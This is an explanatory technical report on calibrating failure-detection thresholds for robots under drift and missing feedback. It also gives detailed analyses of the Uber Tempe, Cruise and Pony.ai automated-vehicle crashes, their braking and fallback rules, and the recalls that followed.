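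Small calibration sets make such drift hard to recognise. Ward and colleagues repeatedly split 14 successful runs into seven for setting the threshold and seven for testing it, aiming to raise no alarm on 85% of successful runs. The average share without an alarm ranged from 65% to 88% across the scores they compared, and for their best monitor the share had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits. One extra alarm changes the result of a seven-run test by 14 percentage points, and it could mean a worn gripper or just an unusual run.

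A policy update (a new version of the control network) can change the scores. Lee and Har found that PFD's alterations to the network worked best at a size of 0.6 on the simulated robot. After they retrained the same model for their real arm, the best size was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC was only 0.40, worse than chance. That comparison used only 30 runs, but it suggests that a team should recheck both the score itself and the threshold after an update.

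The simplest way to correct gradual drift is to recalibrate on a schedule. Suppose the scores of successful runs in the opening example rise by 0.1 a week. After ten weeks, the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 26%. If the team recalibrates every four weeks, the rate reaches only about 11% before each correction. Each recalibration needs at least 19 new successful runs to support a 5% limit. A fixed schedule can't handle sudden changes, so a new camera or software version requires recalibration before the robot returns to work.

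Drift tests can show when to recalibrate by comparing recent data with data from normal operation. They may react to a harmless change, such as a repainted wall, and miss a small change that matters, such as a gripper losing its hold. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, therefore use drift tests mainly to decide when to check more outcomes. Their system works as follows:

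1. It compares recent inputs with a reference set, using the network's internal features and the entropy of its output.
2. It requests the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate.
3. If the bound is within the target, the system continues and may make cheap corrections, such as recalibrating.
4. If the bound exceeds the target, the system hands cases to a person and moves towards retraining the model or restoring an earlier version.

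In tests on streams of classification data, the method kept the error rate within the target almost all the time with moderate overhead. It did better than retraining on a schedule or adapting constantly. It depends on sampling at random and learning the right answer afterwards.

### A threshold that updates itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to correct a conformal threshold after every case. A robot could use it to control false alarms. The software keeps a working level α_t, sets the threshold that this level gives on the calibration scores, and updates the level after each successful run:

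α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

In this formula, α is the target false-alarm rate, and err_t is 1 if the successful run set off an alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the level changes. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A successful run without an alarm raises the level by 0.00025, which lowers the threshold. These changes balance out when one successful run in 20 sets off an alarm.

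Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target however the data change. After T cases, the gap is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. In the robot example this is 191/T, so the proof needs 19,100 successful runs to bring the average within one percentage point of the target. The rule usually works faster than this worst case. If successful scores suddenly rise by 1, as in the opening example, about 70 successful runs would on average bring the false-alarm rate down from 26% to 9%, given a large calibration set. That is still a long time for whoever answers the alarms.

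A larger step size adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more. With a step size of 0.05, one false alarm lowers the level from 5% to 0.25%. For 50 calibration runs, the conformal ranking rule gives no finite threshold when the level is below 1/51, or about 2%. The monitor would then raise no alarms until after seven more successful runs, so it would miss any failure before then.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) notes that the method is prone to such infinite limits after a series of errors. A designer could set a minimum level to keep the monitor on, but *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the same update in safety analysis, states the guarantee only for a level with no such minimum.

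### What an aborted run leaves unknown

The update needs to know whether each alarm was false. If the alarm makes the robot abort, nobody finds out whether the run would have failed. A run that continues shows its outcome, so the missing information is exactly what the threshold needs. Simple ways of filling the gap all go wrong:

- If the software assumes that every aborted run would have failed, it never records a false alarm. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, the level doubles to 10% after 200 quiet successful runs and continues to rise, so the robot stops more and more often.
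- If the software counts every abort as a false alarm and updates after every run, it holds aborts to 5% of all runs in the long term. When 10% of runs would fail, it can catch at most half of them.
- If the team recalibrates using only runs that finished, the successful runs with the highest scores are missing. A 5% limit then produces a real false-alarm rate of 9.75% after the first recalibration and 14.3% after the second, even if nothing about the robot has changed.

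Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study a similar gap in feedback in document search, where the user can identify the right document only if it is on the list. Their method assumes the cases come from one unchanging population. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption and notes that most methods for changing data need the true answer every time.

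Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, treat an even harder case, in which the system can either act or learn the right answer, but not both. They have the system ask for the answer at random moments. The share of rounds in which it asks is one divided by the cube root of the number of rounds, which is 10% of 1,000 rounds or 1% of a million. The guaranteed limit on the gap between actual and target coverage shrinks at the same rate.

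A robot team could apply this idea by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue. Zhao and colleagues provide a suitable update for outcomes that are only sometimes visible. It moves the threshold q directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t / p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t.

Here obs_t is 1 if the outcome is visible and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability of seeing it. Dividing by p_t weights each visible outcome to account for the missing ones, so a false alarm with a one in ten chance of being seen counts ten times.

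Someone has to accept the extra failures when flagged runs continue. In the earlier tray example, 90 of the 585 alarms in 10,000 deliveries were real, so continuing a tenth of the flagged runs would mean about nine more dropped trays. A person could stand by to catch them, but if that person steps in early, no one learns whether the robot would have dropped the tray.

Human takeovers can substitute for the missing outcomes. *ValueFormer* (2026) describes a monitor trained partly on the moments when an operator took control. With these labels added, the monitor flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, and its median warning time doubled to 2.4 seconds, with the same false-alarm rate. But the test also used takeovers to define a mistake. If an operator habitually steps in too soon, a monitor trained this way will learn to warn too soon.

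In simulation, researchers can restore the robot to the moment of the alarm and try several responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this 128,340 times, at regular points in each run. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded at least half the time by carrying on. That number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, sometimes put down what it held, and backed away. So how an aborted run would otherwise have ended depends partly on what else the robot could have done.

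They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can tolerate if it stops and restarts after every alarm. In those tests, 13.7% of runs failed. Immediately stopping a run that would fail saved time equal to 0.23 of a reset, while stopping one that would succeed wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the replacement attempt. Because successes outnumbered failures by more than six to one, even a detector that caught every failure instantly would only break even at a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The SAFE-style monitor had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% and added the equivalent of about half a reset to the time per completed task.

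These figures include only time, not damage. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. If a failure would break a tray of glasses, many more false alarms are acceptable.

### Letting a deployed threshold move

The best evidence for adjusting thresholds as conditions change comes from settings where the outcome soon becomes known. Gibbs and Candès tested their adjustment rule on the volatility of 12 stocks, where each prediction could be checked daily. They aimed for intervals that contained the true value 90% of the time. The adaptive intervals stayed close to that rate for all 12 stocks, while fixed intervals were far from it for some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

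Zhao and colleagues tested their update on a seven-jointed arm that wiped a surface with a sponge. When the human expert changed from a straight wipe to a zigzag, the robot became less certain and asked for more help than a robot using an older method, so it learned the new movement faster from the expert's corrections. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee applies over the long run, but robot deployments end.

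Newer systems adjust robot monitors in similar ways. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) presents a monitor that updates its score and threshold from the outcome of each run, using adaptive conformal inference for the threshold. It also describes ARMADA, which moves its threshold after missed failures and false alarms, and TimelyDAgger, which uses feedback from an expert. All three need a person or an automated system to report what happened.

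The main argument against moving the threshold automatically is that a rule that controls false alarms can increase missed failures. If wear makes successful runs look shakier, their scores move closer to those of failed runs. In the opening example, the rule would raise the threshold from 1.645 to 2.645 to bring false alarms back to 5%, but the monitor would then catch only 64% of failures instead of 91%.

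Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how often the robot fails. If a stop costs 1 and a failure costs 50, as with the tray, and stopping averts the whole loss, raising the threshold lowers the average cost per delivery from 0.31 to 0.24 when 1% of runs fail, but increases it from 0.76 to 1.92 when 10% fail. Wear tends to make failures more common, so the rule may raise the threshold when a lower one would be better.

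When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had software choose the threshold with the lowest cost on validation data, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the later test. Raising no alarms may be sensible if a failure only wastes time, but it would be dangerous if the cost model left out objects the robot could break.

For a robot that can cause damage, the evidence supports letting software adjust the threshold only within a range that the team has tested on both successful and failed runs. A person should approve any threshold outside that range, after checking a random sample of outcomes. If the proposed threshold keeps rising, the team should inspect the gripper and cameras before accepting it.

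## Uber's test car in Tempe and braking held back to avoid false alarms

The engineers who built Uber's self-driving test cars also worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for something that isn't there may cause a crash behind it, so they made the software wait one second before any emergency braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

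### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The timeline below comes from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
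|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Radar detects her about 107 m ahead, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
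| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The wait ends; a warning sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The driver takes the steering wheel |

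The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had lost a little speed before the impact, mostly because it was already slowing down for a right turn.

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects of its kind, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path if it classified them as pedestrians and tracked them continuously. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian. The car therefore travelled about 85 m between first detecting her and recognising an emergency.

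### When the car was allowed to brake

Once the software recognised a danger, it followed these rules:

1. The situation was an emergency if preventing a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration itself changes.
2. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could take over during this time, but no sound told her that the wait had begun.
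3. If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
4. If it could not, the car sounded a warning and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

Under the cost rule described earlier, a machine should respond more strongly as the expected loss rises. Uber's car did the opposite once the braking it needed exceeded the limit. Waiting also made step 3 nearly useless for a real obstacle. If an obstacle stays in the lane and the car needs more than 7 m/s² to stop in time, it will need even more one second later. The car could brake hard after the wait only if something had changed, such as the obstacle's position.

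Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable in a system still in development. In its formal finding, it criticised the system's design for not braking when a crash had become unavoidable.

### How much the braking rules contributed

The logged speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. Stopping in that distance would have taken a steady deceleration of about 0.85 g. Police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road, but the software's limit was 0.71 g. A rough calculation gives the speed at which the car would have reached her under other rules:

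| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | About 30 mph |
| The same, with jerk of up to 20 m/s³ | About 22 mph |
| Immediate braking at 0.92 g | Stops 1 to 2 m short |

The calculation treats her as standing still, and the last row assumes the brakes reach full force instantly, which real brakes can't do.

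Removing only the one-second wait would have changed little. The software would still have calculated that it couldn't prevent the crash, and would have begun its warning and gradual slowdown a second earlier. The rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe mattered more, and so did the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s², and this one had 1.2 seconds left.

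The car, a Volvo XC90, had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed her in 17 variations, because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

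### The driver's part

Under Uber's rules, the driver had to act when the software would not. She was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her.

The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. This estimate seems cautious, because it appears to allow 2.1 seconds for braking, the time a full stop takes. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed in that time, so a driver could have started braking somewhat later and still stopped before reaching her.

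The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It cited two other contributing factors: the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

Uber had reason to doubt that its drivers would always be watching the road. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this driver had driven it 73 times, so an uneventful trip was normal. In autumn 2017, the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule on phone use, even though it seldom checked the recordings from inside the cars.

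The rules also gave the driver very little help. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash and signalled the driver a second later, which would have left even an alert person waiting for the signal about 0.2 seconds to react. Handing over to the driver could work only if she had noticed the danger before the software detected it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes to the car:

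- The software no longer waited before emergency braking. Uber had shortened the delay in stages and checked the effects before removing it.
- The car braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of the crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
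- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

Uber also put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at a distance of 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It correctly predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

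The improvement in the simulation came from better classification and prediction, so it provides little evidence about the one-second wait. With four seconds left, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.6 m/s², well below the old emergency limit, and the wait would never have begun.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait, but it was testing at 25 mph or less. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph and about 29 m from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can watch an object for longer before it has to brake hard, so fewer doubtful cases become emergencies. These tests therefore don't show how many false alarms the car would have had at 45 mph.

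### Cruise and braking too readily

The engineers' concern about false alarms was reasonable. On 12 December 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether cars run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, braked too hard or became stranded in traffic. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), records three crashes and two injuries in a fleet of about 242 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes all three crashes as rear-end collisions after a Cruise car braked hard.

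NHTSA had counted 7,632 hard-braking events by the time it closed the case on 20 August 2024. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) concludes that Cruise cars contributed to ten crashes. Four of these caused injuries, all involving vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which cars became stranded and found no crashes or injuries among them.

According to Smart Cities Dive, the regulator asked Cruise on 17 July 2024 to file a recall. Cruise filed it on 9 August, although The Washington Times (2024) reported that the company considered it unnecessary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and all software from before 14 May 2024, when the company restarted supervised driving. Cruise's *Recall Quarterly Report 24E-067* (2024) shows that every car had received the remedy by late September.

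Ten crashes in 7,632 events is a rate of 0.13%. The regulator counted events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was justified, so the risk from needless braking could be higher. If only a tenth of the events were needless and all ten crashes came from those, the risk would be 1.3%. If a crash caused by needless braking is as harmful as the crash that necessary braking prevents, then under the cost rule hard braking is worthwhile once the chance of a collision exceeds a threshold between 0.13% and 1.3%. Hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is usually much worse than a rear-end collision, which would lower the threshold further. On these figures, fear of false alarms doesn't justify waiting when a collision is likely, though a car that brakes hard at every slight doubt would still hurt people.

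In its recall, Cruise gave three reasons for the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a road user following closely behind, the sensors could be less precise at such short range, or the software could react wrongly to something ahead. Cruise updated the software to improve perception, prediction and planning. NHTSA closed the case partly because the company's data showed less hard braking after the updates.

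A higher threshold for braking might have reduced these events too, but it would have been risky. In October 2023, while NHTSA was investigating Cruise cars for braking too readily, it also opened an investigation into whether they were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise has since ceased operations.

### Tests for false braking

US rules for emergency braking in ordinary cars include tests for both kinds of error. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended a rule of May 2024 that requires such systems on all new light vehicles. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out two false-activation tests, both in daylight at 80 km/h (50 mph):

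- The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick.
- The car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles 4.5 m apart.

Testers run each test with and without a person pressing the brake. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that manual braking would produce, so a small amount of false braking is acceptable.

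These tests can catch a system that mistakes metal in the road or a parked car for an obstacle, but they cover only two scenes, so they can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. Neither scene includes a vehicle following behind, although two of the three causes Cruise listed involved one.

The tests for missed pedestrians also have gaps. The system has to work at speeds up to 73 km/h (45 mph), but the tests with a crossing pedestrian only go up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and those with a pedestrian crossing from the left are run only in daylight. The woman in Tempe crossed from the left at night, in front of a car going about 44 mph.

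NHTSA's automatic emergency braking rule is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029, unless the agency adopts its proposal of 24 November 2026 to move that date to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. NHTSA explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light during preliminary tests. It also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary.

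### What a second costs in metres

A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) covers 2 m in every tenth of a second. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m ahead and the car can brake at 7 m/s². Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, a delay has these effects:

| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Stops after 28.6 m |
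| 0.25 seconds | 5 m | 16 mph |
| 0.5 seconds | 10 m | 25 mph |
| 1 second | 20 m | 36 mph |

In Tempe, the one-second wait used up about 19 of the 22 m that remained.

The delay lets the software recheck whether an alarm is false. If it checks ten times a second and each check clears half of the remaining false alarms, three checks remove seven-eighths of them while the car travels 6 m. Seven more checks remove almost all the rest, but the car travels another 14 m. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the first few tenths of a second. Some false alarms won't clear however long the car waits, because a steel plate may look like an obstacle in every check. The software also has to keep the results of earlier checks, but Uber's discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed.

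A car can also brake gently while it checks. The US false-activation tests allow braking of up to about 0.25 g. If the car in the table brakes at just under that level during the one-second delay, it reaches the obstacle at 27 mph instead of 36. If the alarm is false, the car has lost only about 5 mph, and a driver following behind has had more time to react than in an emergency stop.

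## Pony.ai and Cruise crashes in which the response to a fault did harm

Uber's car in Tempe did too little about a real danger, but in two later crashes in California, a driverless car's reaction to something its software had detected caused harm. A Pony.ai car shut down its driving system over a fault that didn't exist. A Cruise car correctly detected that it had hit something but chose the wrong response.

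### A rounding error in Fremont

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car turned right onto Fremont Boulevard in Fremont, California, and began to change lanes to the left. The car hit the centre divider and a traffic sign during the lane change, damaging its front and undercarriage, according to the company's account in the AI Incident Database's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021). Nobody was hurt.

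NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) contains the company's explanation. While the car was moving, its software ran a diagnostic check on its location. The check incorrectly treated a tiny rounding discrepancy in a calculation as a location mismatch and shut down the driving system. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

At 30 mph, a car travels about 34 m in 2.5 seconds. If it is also moving sideways at 1 m/s, as it might in an ordinary lane change, it drifts 2.5 m, most of the width of a lane, unless something corrects its heading. The car was in driverless mode, so there was no driver to take the wheel (NHTSA, 2022).

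Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless testing permit on 19 November (Insurance Journal, 2021). In March 2022, Pony.ai filed a recall at NHTSA's request. Shepardson reported for Reuters that it was the first recall of an automated driving system.

### How large a mismatch should matter

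Computers store most fractions as the nearest value that fits in a fixed number of binary digits. Two calculations that should give the same answer can therefore differ in the last digit. In the usual double-precision format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails.

A location check can be written as a threshold on the difference between two positions, a and b. It raises an alarm when

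|a − b| > t,

where t is the tolerance. Requiring an exact match sets t to zero, so any difference at all raises an alarm. Suppose the software stores the car's distance north of the equator, which is about 4.15 million metres in Fremont. In double precision, neighbouring values at that size are about half a nanometre apart, the width of a few atoms. An exact-match check would treat that difference in the same way as an error of 10 m. Pony.ai's filing doesn't include the code, but a check that fails on an inconsequential rounding error must have required exact or almost exact agreement.

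A tolerance based on harm starts from how wrong the position estimate can be before the car might leave its lane. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derives such limits from US lane widths, road curvature and vehicle sizes. For a passenger car, the sideways error has to stay below 0.57 m on a freeway and 0.29 m on local streets. The local-street limit is about 600 million times the rounding step in the example.

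The tolerance also has to allow for the errors of a healthy system. Reid and colleagues require 95% of errors on local streets to be within 0.10 m. If the errors follow a bell curve and the check compares the car's estimate with a perfect reference, a system that just meets this requirement would exceed various tolerances this often:

| Tolerance | Healthy checks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 33% |
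| 0.10 m | 5% |
| 0.20 m | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.29 m | 1 in 76 million |

A designer might have the car slow down at 0.20 m and begin a controlled stop before the error reaches 0.29 m. If the check only compares two copies of the same position, a tolerance of a millimetre would be enough, because healthy copies differ only by rounding. The designer still has to know the number format, because in single precision, neighbouring values near 4.15 million are 0.25 m apart, and rounding alone could use up most of the safe margin.

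The limit also depends on what the software uses the position for. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) allows driver-assistance systems on freeways a sideways error of 2.26 m for identifying the road, 1.11 m for identifying the lane and 0.41 m for staying in it. A mismatch of 0.8 m would be a good reason to stop automatic steering, but not to doubt which road the car is on.

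None of these tolerances would make it safe to shut down the driving system during a lane change. Let p be the chance of a crash if the car keeps driving with the suspected fault, and q the chance if it shuts down. If the two crashes would be equally bad, shutting down is better only when p is greater than q. In Fremont, p was close to zero because the fault wasn't real, while q must have been high because the car was heading towards a divider with nobody to steer it. Even with a real location error of half a metre, the car could probably have used its cameras to stay clear of the divider while it braked.

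The remedy addressed the false alarm by correcting how the check interprets rounding errors, but NHTSA's recall report lists no change to the shutdown that follows a real mismatch. California has since addressed that problem with rules of April 2026, which require manufacturers to describe how a vehicle comes to a controlled stop when its normal fallback fails, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

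### Cruise's second movement

The Cruise crash happened in San Francisco at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing the street against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis with its lawyers' report (Cruise, 2024). The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

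| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is about 6.5 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 mph |
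| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels triggers another stop | |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 mph |

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman completely only if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. It also concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan struck her 2.1 seconds before the braking deadline. The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but its planning software did not account for that possibility.

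The company's software chose what to do after a collision as follows:

1. It combined several streams of sensor data and registered a collision when they exceeded a threshold.
2. It sorted the other party into one of two groups, motor vehicles and other large objects or vulnerable road users and other small objects. Anything it couldn't classify counted as a vulnerable road user.
3. It used the object's tracked position just before the impact to decide whether the front, rear, left or right of the car had been hit.
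4. It estimated the severity from this information and chose a response. In this case, a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. A side collision counted as less severe and led to a stop in the outermost lane.
5. If it chose the outermost lane, it checked whether the car was already in an acceptable place. If not, the car drove on to find one.

The car detected the collision. It had difficulty recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it treated unknown objects the same way as pedestrians. However, it misjudged her position because its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and selected the milder response.

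The car then made a second mistake. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Still, the car would have stayed where it was if it had correctly identified either the side of the impact or its lane.

The car stopped again because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). So a threshold on a small discrepancy, the sort of check that caused Pony.ai's crash, prevented worse injuries here, although the software never identified why the wheel had turned differently. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs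 only briefly and didn't classify or track them.

Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car waited only about a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited a few seconds, the staff would have had a chance to keep it still.

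### The changed rule

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's recall report, the car would have remained stationary after the October crash if it had had the update. The report doesn't give the new conditions for choosing between staying and pulling over, so an outsider can't tell whether the car now needs stronger evidence of a side impact before it pulls over or stays stopped after more kinds of collision.

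Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the October crash an "edge case". The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so if the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision by then was between 5% and 39%. A larger fleet would have more of these collisions at the same rate. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Over that distance, cars running the old Cruise software would have had between 0.6 and 6 such collisions on average.

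The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they first met. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

### Three ways to respond

Stopping in the lane, pulling over and handing control to a driver can all be sensible, but they go wrong in different ways. A vehicle programmed to treat them all as safe will sometimes use one when it is dangerous.

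| Response | What has to be true at that moment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | The brakes work, no one is following too closely, and the car isn't on a railway crossing | A rear-end crash or a blocked road |
| Pull over | No one is under or beside the car, the sensors and map are reliable, and there is space to stop | Running someone over or hitting a vehicle in the next lane |
| Hand over | A driver is present, watching the road and has time to react | Nobody controls the car |

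Before the crash, Cruise had a scale of five fault levels, each with its own response. At the lowest level, the car finished its shift. At the next, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. More serious faults made it pull over, slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, or stop quickly in its lane. The scale depended on how well the car could still drive. After hitting the woman, the car could still drive normally as far as its software could detect, so nothing on the scale prevented it from moving. Deciding whether to move also required information about what was under and around the car.

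The cost rule gives a separate threshold for that decision. Suppose dragging a trapped person is as bad as blocking a lane for 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Most people would say it is much worse. If pulling over saves ten minutes of blockage, the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 10/10,000, or 0.1%. A car that has just clipped a parked van's mirror might meet that standard, but one that has hit an unidentified object and has no sensor view of the space beneath it lacks the evidence to meet it. In October 2023, the software relied on the last position it had for the woman. A safer rule would have required positive evidence that the space under and in front of the car was clear.

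A handover needs an earlier threshold because people take time to react. Exponent cites research in which attentive drivers took an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to expected hazards and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. Even with a driver on board, the Pony.ai car's 2.5 seconds would have left little time to regain control. So the software has to keep steering and braking until the driver has taken over.

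A more recent recall involves a similar problem in Avride's driving system, which could respond to a developing traffic conflict by moving the car sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. An operator sits in each car to take over if necessary, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that the sideways move could happen with limited warning, leaving the operator much less time to prevent a collision.

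### Should the car always stay where it stopped?

A simple alternative is for the car to stop after any collision and stay there until a person has checked the scene. It wouldn't have to work out which side was hit or whether it was in the right lane, so neither of the errors in San Francisco would have mattered. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, even if the public is pressing companies to keep roads clear.

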